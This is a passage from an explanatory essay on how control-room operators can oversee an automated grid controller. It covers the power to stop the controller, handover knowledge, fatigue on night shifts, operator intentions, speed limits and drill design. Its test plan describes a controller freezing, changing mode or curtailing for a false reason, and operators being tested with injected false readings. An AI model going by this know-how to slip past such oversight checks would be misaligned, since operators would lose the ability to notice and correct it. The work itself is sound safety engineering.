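| Speed limit and limiter | Arithmetic for the limit, engineering judgement for the rules |
| Early handover and simple fallback | Engineering judgement alone |

### Three o'clock in the morning

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. This is a philosophical argument, not a finding about control rooms, but it works well as a checklist. All four conditions must hold at once, so a good display does not make up for a stop button that has no effect, and a design that works at noon may fail on a night shift.

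Suppose it is 03:00, line A is still out, and one control-room operator is at the desk while a colleague rests. To control the outcome, the operator needs a stop button connected to the limiter, so that it still works if the controller's computer freezes. Pressing it must also be a reasonable option. Without the automatic fallback, stopping the controller in the first seconds after line A failed would have left line B overloaded, so the operator would have had no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash.

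Knowledge can be lost when one operator relieves another. The incoming operator needs to know that line A is out, which mode the controller is in, how much room the battery has and who is responsible for watching the controller. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to AI used in hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. A control room can avoid this by making one person responsible and having that person repeat the main facts aloud when taking over.

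Self-control here means being able to pay attention and act on a decision. Sterz and colleagues say that severe lack of sleep and very dull work can leave someone without it, and a quiet night shift can combine both. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues tested 204 students on simulated air traffic control in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025). The automation missed six of 30 conflicts between aircraft, and the students had to resolve those themselves. They resolved fewer when they felt more tired, or busier than usual for them.

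More automation made the students slower to step in, but it did not change the effect of fatigue. Switching the controller to Advise at night might therefore not protect a tired operator, and it would give them more to do. A lower speed limit is a better remedy. If the slow responses at night take 20 minutes instead of 12, the limit falls from 5 to 3 megawatts a minute.

If the operator falls asleep, a faulty controller could cut 60 megawatts in 12 minutes under the limiter's rules so far, and then keep cutting. At night, the limiter should therefore renew the allowance only after the operator has entered the current mode and the line that is out. This takes a few seconds, and a wrong answer shows that the operator has lost track. If nobody answers, the controller goes into Hold, and the fallback still protects the lines.

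The last condition, suitable intentions, depends largely on management. Operators may hesitate to keep exports at 120 megawatts as a precaution because it costs $2,000 an hour. Sterz and colleagues point out that they may also hesitate to stop the controller if they have to justify it in a report. A company could therefore ask for the same short note whether operators stop the controller or let it continue.

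### Testing the people as well as the controller

Before the controller goes into service, it should run in Advise mode long enough to cover storms, maintenance work and low demand. Engineers can then compare its proposals with what operators did. They should also test the limiter with commands it ought to block, such as a cut of 80 megawatts when no line has failed.

The operators need tests too. In a simulator, trainers can freeze a meter, stop the controller without an alarm, change its mode or make it curtail the wind farm for a plausible but false reason. For each fault, they should record when it first became visible on a display, when the operator noticed it, when the operator identified it correctly and when the controller stopped. These times show what needs fixing. If a fault takes four minutes to appear on any screen, training cannot shorten that delay. Sterz and colleagues cite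 evidence that practice with a system's errors helps people recognise them later, so the tests also serve as training.

A handful of tests is not enough to establish T. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one response in 20 takes longer than 12 minutes, a company would need 59 tests in a row without a late response. After 30 such tests, the true share of late responses could still be almost one in ten. The 59 tests come to two or three each for a staff of 25, but the company would need a separate set of night tests to get a figure for nights.

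People in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so their response times will probably be shorter than in real operation. Once the controller is in service, supervisors can put it into Hold without warning on a calm day, with exports already below 120 megawatts, and measure how long the operator takes to notice and correctly describe the state of the network. They can also insert a false reading into the displays while the limiter and the protection continue to use real measurements. A second person who knows about the test has to watch the real data and end the exercise if anything happens on the network.

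If such tests become much more common than real faults, operators may assume that every odd reading is a drill. Supervisors should therefore reveal a test only after the operator has dealt with it. They should repeat the tests whenever the controller is retrained.

The results should then set the controller's speed. If slow responses in the first winter take 15 minutes instead of the assumed 12, the limit in Trim drops from 5 to 4 megawatts a minute until the team or its displays improve.
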